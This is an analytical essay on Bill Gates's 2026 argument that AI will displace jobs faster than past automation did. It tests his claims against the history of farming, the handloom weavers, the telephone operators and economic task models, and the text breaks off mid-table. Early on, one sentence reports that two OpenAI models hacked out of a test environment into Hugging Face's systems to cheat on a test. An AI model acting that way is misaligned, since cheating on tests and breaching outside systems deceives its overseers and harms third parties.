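# Why Bill Gates argued in August 2026 that AI differs from past automation

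## Gates's essay and the steps of its argument

On 26 August 2026 Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published an essay of nearly 6,000 words about artificial intelligence on his personal website. *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) has a longer headline there: "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." An abridged English version appeared elsewhere as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, and a full Italian translation as *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*. Gates describes three risks: job losses, harm from criminals (and perhaps from AI systems themselves), and the effect of AI companions on children. He also writes at length about benefits in health, farming and public services.

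In the passage on jobs, Gates takes a side in an old dispute over the fear that machines will leave people without work. The usual reply is that new jobs have replaced lost ones in the past. Farm machinery took work away from farmhands, for example, and later generations found jobs in factories and offices. Gates accepts that record. He told the New York Times, in an interview that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that past breakthroughs had created more jobs than they eliminated. But he said the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", which he admitted was "a hell of a claim".

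### Why he published it in August 2026

The interviews explain the timing better than the essay does. Gates told the Times that technology had truly stunned him three times. In 1980 he first saw a graphical user interface, the forerunner of today's windows and icons. In 2022 the leaders of OpenAI came to his house to demonstrate what soon became ChatGPT. In 2026 he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he said these systems are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

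That is only an impression, though an expert's impression is worth something. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, noted that Gates's essay cites no specific example of the technology's advances. She supplied OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

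His other motive was the industry's conduct. He told the technology news site GeekWire that people in AI had for years named points at which they would stop and think hard: when AI made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, when people became emotionally dependent on it, when it wiped out large numbers of jobs, and when its makers began to lose control of it. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. He thought government had not filled the gap. In early August the White House had finalised a framework that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, with no licensing requirement. Gates said the whole thing "seems so empty to me" and that he could not see what would happen if a model failed.

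He also says that AI executives share his fears in private but keep quiet because they are raising enormous sums of money. This is hearsay to anyone outside those conversations. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he estimated that on the current course there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

### Tasks, jobs and the spread of a technology

Automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. A task is one piece of work, and most jobs consist of many tasks.

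A receptionist at a dental practice books appointments, sends reminders, takes payments, argues with insurers and calms frightened patients. If the practice buys a phone assistant that books appointments by itself, the software replaces the receptionist at that task, which economists call substitution. If the software only drafts the reminders, and the receptionist corrects and sends them, it makes the receptionist more productive. Whether the job survives depends on how many tasks the software takes over and what the practice does with the hours it saves.

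Adoption is when the practice first switches the assistant on, which can take an afternoon. Diffusion is the longer process by which the technology spreads through the economy until it changes how people organise work. By then, most practices have an assistant, and some have rearranged the front desk around it, perhaps with one receptionist serving three practices. Diffusion can take decades, and most of what matters for employment happens during it.

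### The argument in six steps

Gates does not number his points, and he scatters them over several parts of the essay. In logical order they run as follows.

1. AI can replace human thinking, whereas earlier machines left the thinking to people.
2. AI still makes mistakes, but researchers are fixing that quickly.
3. AI needs no long run-up. The personal computer took twenty years to change work significantly, because developers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn the tools. AI runs on devices people already own and understands ordinary language.
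4. It will therefore reach many industries within a decade, where earlier transitions took generations.
5. Many jobs will disappear for good, and without the right policies the new ones will be far fewer.
6. So governments must start preparing now.

Only the fifth step has outside sources behind it. Gates asserts the rest, sometimes with an example or a reason.

Gates's whole argument rests on the claim that AI "can replace and exceed human cognition", as quoted in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026). He supports this claim by contrasting AI with Americans' move from agriculture to office work, which he writes took several generations and created jobs that required human thinking. This time AI can do the thinking as well, so the kind of work that took in displaced people before can itself be automated.

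On reliability, Gates recalls AI failing at a simple Sudoku and miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", then points to newer models that check their own work. He gives no error rates. Reliability matters to his argument because he thinks the biggest change for workers will come when AI makes almost no errors. Companies could then use it without human checks and would have a strong financial reason to do so. Until then, someone still has to check its work, such as the bookings at the dental practice.

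The twenty-year figure for the personal computer comes from Gates's own experience. He is very well placed to give it, though he does not say how he dates the start or the end. The figure describes diffusion, but the fact that people already own the devices bears mainly on adoption, so the comparison mixes the two. Gates partly addresses this by arguing that people had to learn to use the PC and fit it into their business procedures, whereas AI adapts to its users and can learn from existing data and the training video made for new staff. That would shorten the time people spend learning, but it is less clear that it would shorten the time businesses need to reorganise.

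Gates's ten-year forecast covers law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing. He expects robots to begin competing with people at some physical tasks, in construction and hospitality for example, by the end of the decade. Once a company adopts AI and uses the savings to cut prices, its rivals come under great pressure to follow, and if established companies hold back, start-ups will adopt it. Gates also told the Times that this breadth matters because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, one industry will have little room to take in the people another has shed if AI moves through the whole economy. This is probably the most important link between the fourth and fifth steps of his argument, and it is easier to find in the interview than in the essay.

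Gates links to two sources for his claim that jobs will disappear for good. One is a US Labor Department history of the Great Depression, when unemployment reached roughly 25 per cent in 1933 and eventually fell as demand, investment and growth returned. He writes that AI "may not reach this level" but that its effect will not pass with the economic cycle. The other is a Stanford study of payroll data, which he cites for a fall in employment among young workers in especially vulnerable jobs. Neither source shows that jobs will be lost "forever", because the Depression is the case he says AI will not resemble, and a fall in young people's employment over a few years could still turn out to be temporary.

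Gates predicts, as Axios summarises it, "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment. That would be true even if AI destroyed ten million jobs and created twelve million, but Gates evidently means that total employment will shrink, since he goes on to ask how an economy built around employment can work if fewer people have jobs, or if many people work fewer hours. He does not estimate the size of the fall. He expects lower costs to create new demand in a few areas, including software engineering, which would limit the net loss there as long as people remain better at some of the tasks, such as design. He also expects most of the new jobs to require skills that take many years to learn, so they would not help much with the losses among the entry-level and mid-level workers he thinks are most at risk.

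Gates calls for preparing now because government is slow to act on a change this fast. He argues that building the institutions will take years, so "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly" on them.

Gates makes two separate claims across the six steps, one about what AI can do and one about how fast it spreads, and either could be true without the other. If AI can replace most human thinking but companies take forty years to reorganise around it, many jobs may vanish for good, but a generation of workers can retire in the meantime. If AI spreads within a decade but leaves plenty that people do better, the decade will be rough, but employment can recover afterwards. Gates needs both claims for his full conclusion, but a reader who doubts that the jobs will vanish forever could still accept his advice to start preparing on grounds of speed alone.

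### What the proposals reveal about his forecast

Gates proposes new national and international institutions to manage the transition and a category of "Human Reserved" work, which society would keep for people even where machines could do it. He also proposes taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and bill usage.

The jobs Gates wants to reserve for people are the best clue to how far he thinks AI will replace human workers. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to outperform people at such a wide range of work that retraining will not be enough, and that he suggested childcare and jury service as candidates for protection. He told GeekWire that he had been using Anthropic's chatbot Claude to look for ways to raise the reserved share of work to 40 per cent, with shorter workdays and earlier retirement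 to spread the remaining work. This search implies that he does not expect the market to leave people most of the work.

### His financial interests

Gates raises the question of bias himself. He has profited enormously from the technology industry and still has financial ties to it, although he has diversified his portfolio. He also works with Microsoft and other AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through the foundation. He writes that any profits from his investments will go to the foundation, and that readers must decide whether all this biases his view.

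It is hard to say which way a financial stake in AI would cloud Gates's judgment. An investor in AI gains when the public believes that machines are about to out-think people, and loses when governments tax tokens. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* credited him with an essay that does not read like a sales pitch disguised as a call for safety. Still, people who have money in AI commonly believe that it is improving extremely fast, and that belief supports the second, third and fourth steps of the argument.

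### How his view changed

Gates was already worried about the pace of automation in February 2017, when he proposed a robot tax in an interview with the business site Quartz. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, quoted his example that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot doing the same work should be taxed similarly. According to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, the tax was meant to slow the spread of automation, at least temporarily, and to fund other types of employment. Gates recalls that most people found the idea strange.

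Gates was far more cheerful during the first wave of enthusiasm about ChatGPT. In March 2023, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, he described an OpenAI model answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly on an advanced school biology exam, and he ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. He already saw that much of the work in sales, service and accounting requires decisions but not continuous learning, and that companies could train AI on the material they use to train staff. He concluded then that AI would "empower people to do this work more efficiently". In 2026 he uses nearly the same observation, now about training videos, as one of his reasons for expecting AI to spread so fast.

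His view of caring work changed similarly. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that AI would free people for things "that software never will" do, such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. In 2026, he imagines a robot telling a patient about an incurable disease and writes that there is "no technical reason why it couldn't", only that it shouldn't. He now wants society to set a limit that he used to attribute to the technology.

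Gates has changed his view most sharply on whether history is a good guide to AI. In July 2023, in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he relied mainly on past innovations. After the first car crashes, he argued, people did not ban cars but adopted speed limits, safety standards and licences. "We've done it before," he wrote, a line Kelly quoted near the top of a CNN report, *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle*. He thought AI's effect on jobs would be less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution's but certainly as big as the PC's, and noted that word processors had changed office work without eliminating it. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, summed up the lesson as "Take comfort from history". In 2026 Gates calls such analogies misleading and uses the PC to show how AI differs from earlier technology.

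Gates's 2026 argument is partly consistent with his July 2023 post, which dealt only with risks that were already present or soon would be. The post expressly set aside any future AI that could learn any subject or task. Gates wrote that such a system might be a decade or a century away and would raise profound questions. So he has changed his mind partly about history and partly about how soon it would arrive.

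He has also softened towards slowing AI down. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and computer scientists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause on advanced development. Gates said that May that you probably hurt yourself "if you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else" (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). By August 2026 he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI globally. He does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives are too strong, so he still sees the practical obstacle he saw in 2023.

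Gates had expressed similar ideas before the essay. In February 2025, according to Huddleston in *Bill Gates*, he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that within a decade people would no longer be needed "for most things". In his annual letter of January 2026, published by Pringle (2026) in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, he wrote of challenges "very different from past innovations", suggested that society might keep AI out of some areas, and urged everyone to use 2026 to prepare. But he still found the effect on jobs "hard to model". He wrote that AI had made software developers at least twice as efficient, and that cheaper code creates more demand for code, just as the computing market grew when its prices fell. In January he presented this growth in demand as something that sometimes happens when a technology improves rapidly, but by August he treated it as an exception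 for a few areas.

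## Where workers went in earlier transitions

Gates briefly describes a move from farms to offices that took place over several generations and led to jobs that needed human thought. His account is broadly accurate, but it leaves out that the people who lost work to machines were often not the people who got the new jobs.

### From the farm to the office

The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that about three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800 and about half in 1880. QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) gives later figures from the White House Council of Economic Advisers: 41 per cent in 1900, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 2 per cent in 2000. The share is a little lower today.

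Gates is right that the move out of farming took generations. Farming's share of US employment fell fairly steadily between 1900 and 1970, by about half a percentage point a year. The change would have felt more abrupt to someone who started farming in 1945, because that share then fell by three-quarters in 25 years, well within one working life. If AI replaced a tenth of all jobs in the decade Gates describes, people would have to change work about twice as fast as Americans left farming.

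The number of American farm workers kept growing until about 1910. Farming's share of employment fell before then because other kinds of work grew faster and drew in most of the extra workers, many of them immigrants or farmers' children. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2022), Tommaso Porzio, Federico Rossi and Gabriella Santangelo found that new cohorts entering the labour market drove nearly half of the worldwide fall in agricultural employment during the twentieth century. They attributed much of this to schooling. American women born in 1890 averaged just over eight years of schooling and those born in 1925 nearly eleven, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), a study of telephone operators.

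Change between generations is slow because, if people work for about 40 years, new entrants replace only about a quarter of the workforce in a decade. A bookkeeper who loses her job has to find another with the skills she already has, while her daughter can train for something else. If Gates is right about the speed of change, far more of the adjustment will fall on mid-career workers than it did when farming declined.

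"From farm to office" also leaves out a stage. Many people who left farming, or whose parents had, went to work in factories, shops, construction and railways, and most of the later job growth came in services such as schools, hospitals and government. Office work grew throughout, above all for women. In 1900 around 20 per cent of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs, and by 1950 nearly 50 per cent did. Gates's remark about human thought fits office jobs better than assembly-line work. Still, factory workers had to see what they were doing, handle awkward objects and notice when something went wrong, and the machines of the time could do little of that.

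### Britain's handloom weavers and the Engels' pause

Farming declined while the rest of the American economy grew fast. People usually cite Britain's Industrial Revolution, particularly its handloom weavers, as a less reassuring precedent.

The first textile machines helped weavers by mechanising spinning, which made yarn plentiful and raised the demand for people to weave it by hand. Weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770 (at 240 pence to the pound) and 276 pence in 1805, according to figures collected in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then the power loom mechanised weaving as well. By 1830 the weekly wage was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

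Britain still had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, fifteen years after their pay peaked. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson explain in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that the weavers had few other options, and that the factory looms offered lower pay and dangerous conditions. Economic historians disagree about British wages in general, but they agree that weavers' pay collapsed. Farm labourers suffered similarly, on a smaller scale, when threshing machines took away their winter earnings, and many joined the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832.

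The argument about wages in general concerns a period that Allen (2009) called *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in an 1845 book. On the estimates Allen used, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

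Allen explains both phases with one model. New machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits rose from about a fifth of national income in the late eighteenth century to over two-fifths by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists invested part of those profits. Around mid-century, once they had built up enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise along with output. On this reading, workers eventually shared the gains, though many died before wages rose.

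Crafts re-examined the same period with better data and found that real earnings lagged output per worker by much less than in the usual account. He first corrected the 46 per cent figure to 39, then replaced the old output series with annual estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. By 1840 output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level, and real earnings were 27 per cent above theirs.

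His more important correction concerns prices. To find out how well workers lived, one divides their money wages by the price of what they bought. To find out what share of national income they received, one has to divide by the price of what the economy produced. In symbols, where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the amount of output:

labour's share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

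Britain's factories were making cotton cloth and other goods for export at rapidly falling prices, so the price of output fell relative to the cost of living. Between 1800 and 1840, money wages rose by about 16 per cent relative to the cost of living and by about 34 per cent relative to the price of output. Output per worker rose by only about 26 per cent, so labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent to 59.2 per cent, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 49 per cent.

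Allen had anticipated this objection and checked his result using current prices, which also showed labour's share falling, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But he had to rely on the older output figures. His own later estimates, based on contemporary tables of social classes and reproduced by Crafts, put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts therefore has the better case on shares. Profits did grow, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

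A worker's earnings in 1830 bought only about 5 per cent more than they would have in 1800. Crafts attributes this to slow productivity growth and rapid population growth. He estimates that population growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Meanwhile, new kinds of work appeared. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

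Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for traumatic labour-saving technology. This deprives pessimists of a favourite example, but his reasons offer optimists little support. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers, and steam power had its greatest effect on productivity nearly a century after James Watt's patent. The disruption was mild on average because the machines spread slowly and affected only a small part of the economy. Gates says that AI will spread quickly and affect most of the economy.

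### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross studied a case in which one machine replaced one job, city by city, on recorded dates. This made the effects of automation much easier to isolate than in the Industrial Revolution, where historians rely on national averages and patchy wage records.

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its staff were operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all were women, and most were under 26. About 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940). Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

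The rotary dial let callers connect local calls themselves. Each switch-over took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out. The timing often had little to do with the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the switch-overs from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then used census records to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not, before and after the change. Their main sample covered 2,845 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

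The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. This removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the affected towns.

To find out what happened to the women who already worked as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next, which is hard because most of them changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had put together online to trace about 27,000 operators over a decade, and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

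Ten years later, women whose exchange had been automated were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a drop of roughly a third. Operators over 25 did worst. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs their age group lost. Among former operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation made a move to a lower-paid occupation about 10 points more likely. Few found other work in the telephone industry or at private switchboards. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found 51 of them in work a year later, though many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

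The next generation did much better. The share of young women in work did not fall after the switch-over (the estimated change is a rise of 0.03 percentage points), even though the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. These women found other jobs. Among those in work, the share employed as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and as typists and secretaries by 0.5 points. This does not fit well with the idea that displaced workers move up into jobs that need more thought, since waitressing grew more than typing and secretarial work, and the average pay level of young women's occupations fell by about 1 per cent.

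The finding that employment held up is also imprecise. Feigenbaum and Gross's best estimate is that employment did not fall, and several further checks support this. But the margin of error is wide enough that, by the usual 95 per cent standard, they cannot rule out a fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs.

Feigenbaum and Gross considered the possible explanations for why other jobs appeared. Young women did not seem to have found work by accepting lower pay, since the limited wage data show no sign of a general fall in wages. They also did not push other groups out of these occupations. Cheaper calls cannot explain the new jobs either, because dial telephones did little for productivity. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers noticed a supply of capable young women and found new uses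 for them. The new demand for labour that came from new tasks, which economists call the reinstatement effect, roughly made up for the demand lost when machines took over existing tasks, which they call the displacement effect.

The recovery depended on other local employers wanting to hire these women. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand, job losses seem to have outweighed new hiring. That fits Gates's point about breadth, since secretarial jobs were available only because nobody was automating them at the same time.

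Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone operators were a small part of the workforce compared with the people whose jobs AI might affect. They also point out that the operators' case was harsher in some respects. The machine existed purely to replace labour, and it eliminated jobs more abruptly than most threatened occupations are likely to lose theirs. Across the country, though, the change was slow. Only 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* attributes this delay to the fact that switching calls was tied up with nearly everything else the company did. A young woman in a town that had switched to dial could often find another town or employer that had not yet changed.

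### New job titles and Mark Mills's reply

*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, estimated that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify people's answers, and it adds titles as they come into use. The four economists compared successive editions to find when titles such as "conference planner" and "wind turbine technician" first appeared. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, puts the 60 per cent figure in a headline as a reason to doubt the gloomier forecasts about AI.

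A reply to Gates, *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future* (Mills, 2026), misstates this figure. It says Autor documented that some 60 per cent of the job categories of about 1950 "have since disappeared", which the study does not support. Suppose a town still has all ten of the job titles it had in 1940, but 60 of its 100 workers now have newer titles. The share of workers in newer titles, which is what the study measures, is 60 per cent, while the share of old titles that have disappeared is zero.

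Old occupations rarely disappear. The economist James Bessen traced the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Usually an occupation shrinks, as farming has in the United States, or its tasks change while its name stays the same.

The mistake does not undermine Mills's wider argument. His next claim, that most people now work in kinds of jobs that did not exist before, is close to what Autor and his colleagues found. He also notes that the hours of labour needed to make a car fell nearly fourfold between 1910 and 1930, and those needed to make a ton of steel fell sevenfold. He adds that President Kennedy set up an office in the 1960s to deal with the threat of automation. Mass unemployment did not follow in the 1960s. But Gates already accepts that past automation followed this pattern,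 so more examples do not answer his claim that AI breaks the pattern.

The job titles study is less reassuring than the people who quote it tend to suggest. A new title doesn't always mean an entirely new kind of work, because old jobs also split into specialisms. More importantly, Autor and his colleagues found that inventions that help workers do more led to new job titles and more demand for workers, while inventions that automate their tasks reduced demand. Over the last four decades of their data, the harm from automating inventions grew, but the benefit from helpful ones did not. New work between 1940 and 1980 was mostly middle-paid factory and clerical work, the kind a displaced operator could hope to get. Since 1980 it has been mainly highly paid professional work, along with some low-paid service jobs. This shift began long before today's AI, and it fits Gates's prediction that most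 of the new jobs will require skills that take years to learn.

### How fast occupations have changed

These cases all concern particular groups, and other cases could easily give a happier or grimmer picture. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers studied the whole American labour market instead. They measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in each period since 1880 by adding up the rises and falls in each occupation's share of employment. A period scores highly if a large part of the workforce ends up in different lines of work.

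Research on US occupational change found that the calmest period was 1990 to 2017, even though the internet arrived in those years. Jobs shifted faster in earlier periods, as farming declined and then factory work did too. The PC, Gates's point of comparison, therefore had much of its effect during a relatively calm period. The American economy has coped with faster occupational change than most people now working have ever seen. But those earlier shifts took decades, and a return to their pace would feel like a shock to people used to slower change.

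The economy as a whole came through these transitions well, but mid-career workers like the weavers and the older operators did poorly. In every case, the displaced workers or their children moved into work that the new machine could not do. Gates oversimplifies slightly when he implies that earlier machines left all the thinking to people, because the automatic exchange took over the small mental task of matching a number to a line. But it could not type letters or wait tables. No earlier machine could also learn the jobs that displaced workers moved into, so the record does not show what happens to employment when a machine can.

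One bleak precedent involves animals rather than people. A picture in Lichtenberg's article shows a farmer ploughing with a horse, and its caption raises the question of whether work will go the way of "this job, or of this animal". Farmers' children found other work, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because engines could pull better and people had hardly any other use for the animals.

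## What work is left when machines can think

People have done better than farm horses because employers kept finding work that people could do and machines could not. If AI makes thinking plentiful, businesses will presumably still come up with new kinds of work, but they may not have any reason to hire people for it.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a model that economists often use to study automation. Imagine all the tasks in the economy on a line one unit long, running from N − 1 to N, with the newest tasks at the top end. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, workers' share of income is the length of their part of the line, N − I. The wage bill, meaning everything employers spend on labour, is then

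wage bill = Y × (N − I)

where Y is the value of output.

Automation raises I and shortens people's part of the line (the displacement effect). But it also makes production cheaper, so Y grows and employers need more labour for the tasks people still do, which economists call the productivity effect. New tasks that people do better than machines raise N and lengthen people's part of the line again (the reinstatement effect). For small changes,

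growth of wage bill ≈ growth of Y − (rise in I) / (N − I) + (rise in N) / (N − I)

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 of output, and people do 60 per cent of the tasks and earn $600. Machines then take over another 6 per cent of the tasks, and output rises by 5 per cent. The wage bill falls to 54 per cent of $1,050, or $567. If new tasks bring people's share back to 60 per cent, the wage bill rises to $630, and workers as a group earn more than they did at the start.

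Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate these effects for the United States. The figures below are percentages per year. The wage bill is per head of population and adjusted for inflation. Smaller effects, such as shifts between industries, account for the gap between the first three rows and the last.

| Effect on US labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.5 |
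| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of the wage bill | +2.5 | +1.3 |

New tasks made up for nearly all the labour demand that automation removed in the first forty years, but only half of what it removed in the next thirty. The wage bill kept growing because productivity did, though more slowly. So reinstatement can weaken, and it did so well before ChatGPT was released.

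Acemoglu and Restrepo could not directly observe tasks moving between workers and machines, so they inferred displacement from industries where labour's share of income fell by more than wages and prices could explain, and reinstatement from industries where it rose. They assumed that no industry experienced both within the same five years, so they probably underestimated both effects.

In this model, Gates's claim is that I will catch up with N. People will still invent new tasks, but AI will do them from the start, so reinstatement will stop. The wage bill could still hold steady for a while if output grew fast enough. If workers' share of income halved, for example, output would have to double to keep the wage bill the same.

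Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why reinstatement might fail. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They break work down into very small pieces, such as recalling a fact or reading an expression on a student's face, and argue that a new job only recombines old pieces. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of defining what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before the job existed. A machine that can already do all the pieces can do the new job on the day someone invents it. The many new job titles since 1940 are weak evidence against Gates because the machines of that period could do few of the pieces.

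This argument only works if the machine can do every part of the job. If AI writes a hundred drafts in a minute but cannot tell which are good, the prompt engineer still has a job and may spend the whole day judging drafts.

### The case that cheaper thinking creates more work

David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made the opposing case in May 2026. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, he agrees with the pessimists that "the price of cognition is collapsing". But he thinks they commit the lump-of-labour fallacy by assuming that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every task AI does leaves one fewer for people. People keep wanting more. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week, but people found new things to make and buy instead.

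George also cites the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. George expects people to find more uses for thinking, too, as it gets cheaper. A café owner who could never afford a lawyer or a market researcher might use both if they cost a few dollars. He points to spreadsheets, which made calculation far cheaper. The United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

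He admits in a footnote that demand for some things runs out, since few households want a third car. But he argues that this would apply to AI only if people already had nearly all the thinking they could use, which is absurd when so much remains to do in robotics, space, biotechnology and policy research. He is surely right about that, and pessimistic arguments that assume a fixed amount of work fail.

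Gates's argument does not assume a fixed amount of work, though. He can accept that demand for thinking will grow tenfold and still expect AI to do nearly all of the thinking. In George's example, fossil fuels multiplied the use of energy and still put whalers and woodchoppers out of business. The spreadsheet created work for analysts because people still had to decide which columns were worth adding up. George says that automation "pulls human work up the stack", towards more demanding tasks, but he does not explain why AI would not take over those tasks too.

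His example of travel agents is weaker evidence than he suggests. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, and the average weekly pay of those who remain has risen from 87 per cent of the average for all workers to 99 per cent. George says those who left found work elsewhere, because the share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000. But travel agents were such a small part of the workforce that this share would hardly have changed even if none of those who left had worked again.

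a16z has a stake in the answer, as Gates does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, notes that the firm has invested billions in AI, and that public fear of job losses invites regulation and slows sales. He adds that this does not make its argument wrong.

### Cloth and bank tellers

Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) made a more precise version of the demand argument in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, a response to Gates's proposal for a robot tax. They argued that the effect of automation on employment depends on demand rather than on the technology. Between 1810 and 1910, machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew. Most people in 1810 owned a single set of clothes. As prices fell they bought more, until the average person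 used ten times as much cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century wardrobes were full, so further automation removed jobs, and the US cotton textile industry went from 400,000 workers to 16,000.

Rising demand per person was not enough to preserve those early textile jobs. If a yard of cloth takes a fiftieth of the labour and each person uses ten times as much cloth, the industry needs only a fifth as much labour per head of population. Textile employment grew because the US population also grew about thirteenfold over the century, and because mills took over weaving that people had done at home. Population growth on that scale will not support employment as AI spreads.

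Their best-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the job of handing out money, and the average urban branch went from 20 employees to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. With 13 employees per branch instead of 20, a bank needs about 54 per cent more branches to employ the same number of people. Deregulation also encouraged new branches by making it easier for banks to expand across state lines. Bessen and Cianciolo reported that the number of tellers, counted as full-time jobs, had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000.

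The growth did not last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about half a million tellers in the mid-2010s and about 350,000 in 2023. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still had other reasons to visit a branch. Mobile banking removed many of those reasons, and banks closed branches. Either side of the debate can therefore cite tellers as evidence, depending on the year in which it stops counting.

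### How much demand would have to grow

An example with numbers shows why "part of the work" matters. Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges each client $100 a month, of which $60 pays for labour. AI then halves the hours that each client needs. The price falls by 30 per cent to $70 if the AI costs almost nothing, wages stay the same and the firm passes on the whole saving. To keep all its staff, the firm has to double its number of clients.

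Whether it can do so depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A 30 per cent fall is equivalent to about 35 successive falls of 1 per cent. For sales to double over that range, the elasticity has to be about 1.9, because

1 / 0.7^1.94 ≈ 2

With an elasticity of 1, sales would rise by only 43 per cent and the firm would need 29 per cent fewer staff. The AI will also cost something. If it costs $10 per client, the price falls only to $80, and the elasticity has to be about 3.1 for the firm to need as many staff as before.

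The table returns to AI that costs almost nothing and shows what happens as it takes over more of the work.

| Labour AI replaces | New price | Clients needed to keep all staff | Elasticity needed |
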